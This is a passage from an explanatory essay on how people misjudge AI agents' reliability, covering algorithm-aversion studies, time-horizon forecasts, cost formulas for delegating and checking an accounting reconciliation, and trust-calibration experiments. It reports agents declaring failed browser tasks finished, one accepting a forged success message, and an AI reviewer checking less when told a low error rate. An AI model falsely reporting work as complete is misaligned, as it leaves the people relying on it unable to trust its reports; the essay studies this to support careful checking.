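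## The opposite error: underestimating agents

If the agent had put the employee's first expense claim in the wrong category, the employee would have filed the claim by hand and might never have considered giving the agent the accounts. Such pessimism would rest on as little evidence as the optimistic conclusion did. One failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, and Laplace's formula still gives the agent a one-in-three chance of getting the next claim right. Because agents' competence is uneven, one that struggles with an expense form may also be good at matching payments to invoices.

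Underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates. People who delegate too much keep getting results, and the failures they notice may change their minds, but people who give up on agents get no more results to learn from. If 100 people each try an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, about ten will see it fail on the first attempt. Any who stop there will have no reason to change their opinion, however good the agent becomes.

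### Giving up on an algorithm after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people react to a machine's mistakes in five experiments with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, people used application data to predict how MBA students had ranked among their classmates, and a statistical model predicted the same rankings. Participants first saw either 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results, how their own predictions had done, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which paid $1 for each prediction, out of ten, that was within five percentiles of the truth.

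The model was the better choice in all five experiments, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw the model do better. Even those who saw this chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison.

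The model's predictions weren't very good in absolute terms. In the first experiment they would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means the model was within five percentiles only about 18% of the time. The participants' own predictions did worse, at $1.38. People who watched the model make 15 predictions would typically have seen about 12 misses, and they may have been comparing it with a perfect forecaster rather than with themselves. Their own mistakes bothered them less. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human's results clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

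An employee who usually makes three errors in a set of accounts may be making the same mistake if they find two in an agent's version and go back to doing the accounts by hand.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. On average, participants who thought the advice came from other people moved 30% of the way toward it, while those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45%.

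The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Expertise may therefore make people more likely to underestimate a machine, at least in their own field.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. In the weight experiment, nobody had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments, too, participants who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human. People may start with high expectations of a machine and lose confidence quickly once they see it fail. This doesn't always happen. Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err, and many first-time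 users of Manus and Operator remained impressed when their tasks failed.

These experiments on advice all involved predictions or judgements, not agents that carry out long tasks. But if people react to agents similarly, their trust will depend on which errors they see as well as how many the agent makes. A user may lose confidence in an agent that stops with an error message but keep trusting one that posts an unexplained $340 to "miscellaneous".

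Qi and Wang cite a 2026 survey in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done tasks manually in the previous month, and another 33% hadn't used AI at all. These figures don't show how many workers underestimated the tools, because some may have tried them and correctly decided they didn't help.

### Cotra's January forecast

Underestimates are also common among people who follow AI closely. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

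Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. The estimate alone was weak evidence of this, because the lower end of its wide confidence interval was about the same as the previous model's estimated horizon. But Claude Opus 4.6 had also attempted 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, with six runs at each. It solved 14 of them at least once but only four in all six runs, so the result was much stronger evidence of capability than of reliability.

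Cotra had relied mainly on a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year. In her footnotes, a horizon of five hours in January grows by the end of the year to about 16 hours at the average pace since 2019, 43 hours at the pace since 2024, and 54 hours at the pace of 2025 alone. Cotra concluded that the previous year would probably have been a better guide than the previous seven.

Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. In November, The Information reported that the best horizon was about a working week. If that is right, her January median was too low, though she may have overcorrected, since 40 hours would be at the upper end of her original range. The newest models may do better.

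### Other forecasts that people have scored

Forecasters have also been too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
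| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, even though half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But even from the right figure, the two- to threefold annual growth that many of them assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion. Revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so it is only indirect evidence of how useful agents are.

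*AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid progress that Naam criticized, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best model reached 74.5%. The AI Futures Project also thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than predicted.

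The AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts over 2025 but soon brought them forward again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to further revisions. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own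 development, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

The same scenario looked too fast in February and too slow in November, but the two verdicts used different measures. The first covered test scores, revenue and computing power, and the second covered the pace of research at one company. By Naam's measure, the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the scenario was still far too optimistic. Whether a forecaster underestimated agents can depend on which measure people use to score the forecast.

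### When extra length adds little difficulty

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has been surprised by both faster and slower AI progress than he expected. Early in 2025, he saw reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks by August. Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this didn't happen. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

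By March 2026 he had found that he was underestimating agents. He had expected their 50% horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the ratio at about 20. In two projects that would take people years, his agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low and he had to remind them to keep going.

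Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write tests for such a task and keep improving its work until they pass. A bad decision then wastes time but seldom ruins the project. So extra length adds little risk, and anyone who extrapolates from the agent's error rate on short tasks will be too pessimistic. But even on these tasks, Greenblatt expected the horizon at 90% success to be only hours or days at the end of 2026.

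Cotra suggests that very long projects may also be easier than they sound because they can be divided. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, since each action depends on the one before. A month's work is easier to divide, and teams nearly always break a project that would take one person years into smaller parts. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and divide up projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Dividing the work would also help little with the month-end reconciliation, where the steps depend on one another and the job is short enough for one person.

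### How quickly a judgement goes out of date

A correct judgement about an agent may not stay correct for long. Suppose agents complete a job 20% of the time. If their horizons grow tenfold in a year, as the doubling time reported in November implies, and their success curve is as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's, they will complete it about 50% of the time a year later. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, they would complete it about 34% of the time after a year.

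An employee who correctly decided last December that an agent usually fails at the accounts may therefore be wrong to think so this December. But the trend doesn't justify leaving the agent to do the accounts unsupervised, because a 50% chance of success is still far too low for that. By the same calculation, success rises only from 20% to 26% over three months, so there is little reason to repeat the test every week.

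Old failures generally go out of date faster than old successes, because a newer agent can usually still do what an earlier one did. At OpenAI, for example, agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks more than doubled between March and October, and someone who gave up on agents in the spring would have missed most of that improvement. If AI is now speeding up AI research, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, failures will go out of date even sooner.

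All of this describes an average job, and agents can improve much more slowly at a particular one. Greenblatt thinks models' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents, especially in work that is hard to train on. Some obstacles have little to do with ability. If three reconciliations in ten depend on an agreement that nobody wrote down, an agent that never asks about it can't succeed more than 70% of the time, however long its horizon becomes.

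The trend is also less certain for the most recent models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that METR's March correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less, so the uncorrected figures made progress look slightly faster than it was.

### Which error costs more

In Qi and Wang's mathematical model, overestimating AI is the more dangerous mistake. Underestimating it can even raise a firm's profit, because workers who distrust the AI put more effort into each project and start fewer projects, which reduces what the firm spends on running the AI.

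Whether an agent is worth trying on a single job depends mainly on how easily someone can detect a failure. Suppose a programming job would take $600 of a person's time, and running an agent and a thorough set of automatic tests costs $25. If the tests catch every failure, the agent is worth trying even if it succeeds only one time in 20. If it succeeds 20% of the time, a programmer who refuses to use it gives up an average of $95 per job. A programmer who overestimates the agent loses at most $25 per attempt.

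Delegating the reconciliation is riskier if nobody checks it. Suppose the agent saves the firm $600 when it gets the accounts right and costs it $5,000 when it gets them wrong. Delegating saves money on average only if the agent succeeds more than 89% of the time. Using an agent that succeeds 30% of the time loses an average of $3,320 a month, while refusing to use one that succeeds 95% of the time gives up an average of $320. The second loss is also harder to notice, because the firm has no record of the time an agent could have saved.

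Underestimating agents does more harm when a decision lasts a long time or when someone else controls the agent. A firm that signs a three-year contract for work that agents will soon do well may regret it, even if it assessed agents correctly when it signed. A bank takes a greater risk if it assumes agents can't break into its network because the last one it tested couldn't, since attackers may be using a newer one.

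## How to estimate reliability before delegating a long task

The employee can test the agent on past months that the accountant has closed. Each one is a real reconciliation of the right length, with its own missing receipts and inconsistent supplier names, and its correct result is already known.

### Running the trial

Suppose the employee copies the files for each of the last 12 months as they were before the accountant started work on them, and removes the finished accounts so the agent can't find the answers. The months should be consecutive, because an employee who tests only the worst months they remember will underestimate the agent, and one who tests only tidy months will overestimate it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, but that suits a developer who wants to improve an agent more than an employee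 who wants to estimate its reliability.

Some of the information was never in the files, so someone has to play sales and answer if the agent asks about a dinner. The trial should also include months in which nothing is missing, to test whether the agent asks needless questions.

The agent should attempt each month at least three times, and the employee should word the request slightly differently each time, as they would from month to month.

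After each run, the employee should check the ledger itself and not rely on the agent's report. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation is in the database. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests of six text-based agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the agents declared nearly every run finished, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status. These sites were unusually difficult, so false reports should be rarer in ordinary work. The employee should compare the ledger with the accountant's version line by line, because comparing only the totals would miss $340 posted to "miscellaneous".

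For every failure, the employee should write down what the agent did, where the records show it, whether anyone could undo it and roughly what it would have cost. Rabanser and colleagues weight rule violations as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. That range is too narrow for accounts, where one failure might misfile a $12 taxi ride and another might send $20,000 to the wrong firm, so it is better to weight failures by their cost in dollars. Some failures should disqualify the agent however good its average is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting minimum requirements like these before the first run, when nobody is yet tempted to excuse a bad result.

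If the agent fails the same month's accounts on every run, the employee should find out why. Anthropic warns that when a strong model never passes a test task, the task is usually broken, for example because the instructions leave out something the scoring program requires. A test maker would repair the task. But if the accounts can't be completed because nobody wrote down an agreement and nobody is available to explain it, the employee should count the failure, because such gaps are part of the real job.

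### What twelve months can show

Suppose the agent gets eight months right in all three runs, two months right in three of their six combined runs, and two months wrong every time. It has succeeded in 27 of 36 runs, or 75%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeated runs of the same month don't count as new months, so the typical error of this estimate is about 12 percentage points. Treating all 36 runs as independent would reduce that figure to 7 points. The agent's true success rate on months like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

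Even 12 months without a failure would leave a lot of doubt, because the exact version of the rule of three would then rule out only failure rates above 22%.

The pattern of failures may be more useful than the average success rate. If the two months the agent always failed on both involved an unwritten agreement, the employee could ask sales about such agreements every month and put the answers in the folder. The agent might then do as well on those months as on the other ten, where it succeeded 90% of the time. The employee would need to test this on new months, because an explanation based on the original failures will fit them even if it is wrong.

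The results also go out of date when the agent changes. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would normally invalidate earlier evidence, including switching the model or harness, giving the agent access to more consequential actions, and removing an important control. Rerunning a few of the months after such a change would at least reveal a large drop in reliability.

### When delegating pays

If a check finds every error, delegating pays when the cost of the agent and the check, plus the chance of failure times the cost of repair, is less than the cost of doing the work oneself:

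a + k + f × r < h

Here *a* is the cost of the agent, including the time spent on instructions, *k* is the cost of checking, *f* is the probability of failure, *r* is the cost of repair, and *h* is the cost of doing the job by hand.

One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* applies this reasoning to *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work. Experts needed an average of seven hours per task, judges rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than an expert's 72% of the time, and checking took about an hour. The article estimates an average saving of three hours. These figures alone give a saving of about four hours, so the estimate presumably also subtracts time spent writing instructions.

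The time spent checking results limits how much time a model can save, however good it is. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval said that models could do the test's tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that reviewing every result would by itself limit GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speed-up. *GDPval* (2025) found a speed-up of only 1.12 to 1.39 times after also counting the work experts had to redo.

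Checks also miss errors. If d is the share of failures that a check finds and L is the cost of one that gets through, the condition becomes

a + k + f × d × r + f × (1 − d) × L < h

For the reconciliation, suppose the agent costs $25, a check costs $200 and finds 90% of failures, redoing the accounts after a detected failure costs $600, and a missed error costs $5,000. At the trial's 25% failure rate, delegating costs an average of $485 a month ($225 for the agent and check, $135 for repairs, and $125 for missed errors), compared with $600 by hand. This assumes that the employee makes no mistakes, which favors doing it by hand. Delegating breaks even at a success rate of 64%, but we can't tell from the trial whether the agent is above that. If its true success rate is 50%, delegating loses $145 a month, while a rate near 100% would save almost $375.

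The trial costs $900 for 36 runs, plus the employee's time. Saving $115 a month would recover the $900 in about eight months. For a one-time job, a full trial is rarely worth it, and the employee may do better to delegate a small part first.

The least certain numbers are usually d and L. To estimate d, the employee could ask a colleague to plant known errors in a copy of the accounts and count how many the check finds. Hsu and colleagues propose a similar test for people who approve an agent's actions. Instead of guessing L, Lijo works out how high it could be before delegating would lose money. Before counting the cost of missed errors, delegating the accounts saves $240 a month, and 2.5% of months contain an error that gets through. So delegating saves money if such an error costs less than $240 / 0.025, or $9,600.

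Lijo's model of checking suggests that trusting an agent too little is safer than trusting it too much. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and missing one wastes ten hours. A worker who thinks a fairly error-prone AI is ten times more reliable than it is will appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but will lose 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is will lose only about seven minutes.

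It also matters who pays for missed errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that access to AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer even if they judge the AI correctly and act rationally. Suppose a missed error in the accounts costs $5,000 in total, of which the employee bears only $500, in trouble, and the firm bears the rest. Skipping the check costs the employee an average of $150 a month, while doing it costs about $373, mostly in time. But skipping it raises the total cost from $485 to $1,275.

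### A reversible and an irreversible task

Under the same formula, it can be worth delegating one task to an agent that fails half the time but not worth delegating another to an agent that fails once in a hundred tries. In the first task below, the agent merges a year of bank statements into a new spreadsheet, which the employee can check against the bank's totals and transaction counts and delete if it is wrong. In the second, the agent pays suppliers without any review.

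| | Merging statements | Paying suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 99% |
| Agent | $5 | $2 |
| Checking | $40 | none |
| Expected repair | 50% × $300 = $150 | none possible |
| Expected missed errors | none | 1% × $20,000 = $200 |
| Total cost of delegating | $195 | $202 |
| Cost by hand | $300 | $120 |

The cost of paying suppliers by hand includes $20 per run for human error, assuming a person sends $20,000 to the wrong account once in 1,000 runs. For the agent to cost less than paying by hand, it would have to fail in fewer than about 0.6% of runs, and establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 500 trials without a failure.

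A cheaper solution is to have the agent prepare the payments and a person review and release them. If the review costs $30 and catches 90% of the errors, delegating costs about $53. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the cost is back to about $205. An approval step is worthwhile only if the reviewer examines what they approve.

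### What checkpoints do

The employee can delegate the 60 steps in six parts of ten, testing the result after each part and saving a copy of the ledger whenever a part passes. At 98% accuracy per step, the agent gets a part right 82% of the time. If the tests catch every error and the agent can retry each failed part once from the last saved copy, it will complete the whole job in about 82% of runs. With no checkpoints and one retry of the entire job, it would succeed in 51%.

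Checkpoints also reduce wasted work. If the agent can retry until it succeeds, it finishes in an average of 73 steps with checkpoints and 202 without them. A failure in the fifth part wastes ten steps of work, while one discovered at the end wastes all 60.

These figures depend on how well the tests catch errors. If each test accepts one in ten bad parts, unlimited retries will produce correct accounts only 88% of the time. Testing after every step would limit the damage further, but it would require 60 checks, and people who have to approve that many actions tend to stop reading them. Six substantial checks are probably a better use of the employee's attention.

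The order of the work also matters, because restoring a saved copy of the ledger doesn't recover money that has already been sent. Hsu and colleagues rank 12 kinds of action, largely by how hard they are to undo. They class drafts as fully reversible, internal notes as reversible, messages to customers as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible. In the reconciliation, the agent could match every payment and draft every correction in a copy of the ledger. The employee would review the result before the agent changed the real accounts, wrote to a supplier or issued a refund.

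Checkpoints fail when an error passes the test for its own part of the task. If the agent treats two names for one supplier as two firms, each part may still balance, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the supplier's annual statement arrives. Every copy saved after the mistake will contain it. The employee should keep the early copies as well as the latest, though going back to one means redoing all the work that followed.

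Retrying also can't fix an error the agent makes every time, such as not asking about the dinner. A test that doesn't cover unwritten agreements won't catch it either.

### Correcting people's expectations

A trial helps only if people revise their expectations when they see the results. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that they do. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and could then change their answers. For some participants, the assistant had argued for the right answer in every earlier conversation, and for others it had always argued for the wrong one.

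When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

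Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the two-choice questions right, so participants in the experiment could seldom tell good advice from bad on their own. An employee who isn't an accountant would have similar trouble judging the accounts. Comparing the agent's ledger with the accountant's gives the employee the feedback that mattered in the experiment, although the experiment tested conversational advice, not long agent tasks.

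Experience without feedback is a poor substitute for experience with it. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, using a chatbot led people to use it more, but doing the first tasks by hand didn't reduce later use compared with a control group. Feedback doesn't always correct expectations fully, either. Biswas and colleagues found that people's revisions were half as large as they should have been.

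Another approach is to show people how confident the AI is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read a language model's explanations and estimate the chance that its answers were correct. They also measured the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. GPT-3.5's internal confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 75% of the time. People who read its ordinary explanations rated the correct answer higher only 59% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

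The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". When the wording matched GPT-3.5's internal confidence, people rated the correct answer higher 69% of the time, and the average gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy fell from 26 percentage points to 15. For the other two models, the gap fell from 29 points to 23 and from 17 to 11. The researchers simulated this by selecting the trials in which the wording happened to match, so nobody used an assistant that worked this way. People also got no more of the multiple-choice questions right than before, because they rarely knew enough to improve on a doubtful answer. In the reconciliation, however, the employee could pass doubtful entries to the accountant.

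Showing a model's confidence helps only if that confidence tends to be higher when the model is right. The models in this experiment were older ones answering short questions, and their internal confidence distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates from newer models about agents' code, but these were little better than guesses, so displaying them would be much less useful.

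The employee could instead report the trial as a count: "It got 8 of the last 12 months right every time." Counts helped people reason about probability in some of the older experiments, though only a little in Fischhoff's. None of those experiments involved trust in an AI.

Lijo tested how a stated error rate affected an AI reviewer that checked another AI's drafts. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose, though it tended to check everything or nothing. When they gave a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none with the true rate.
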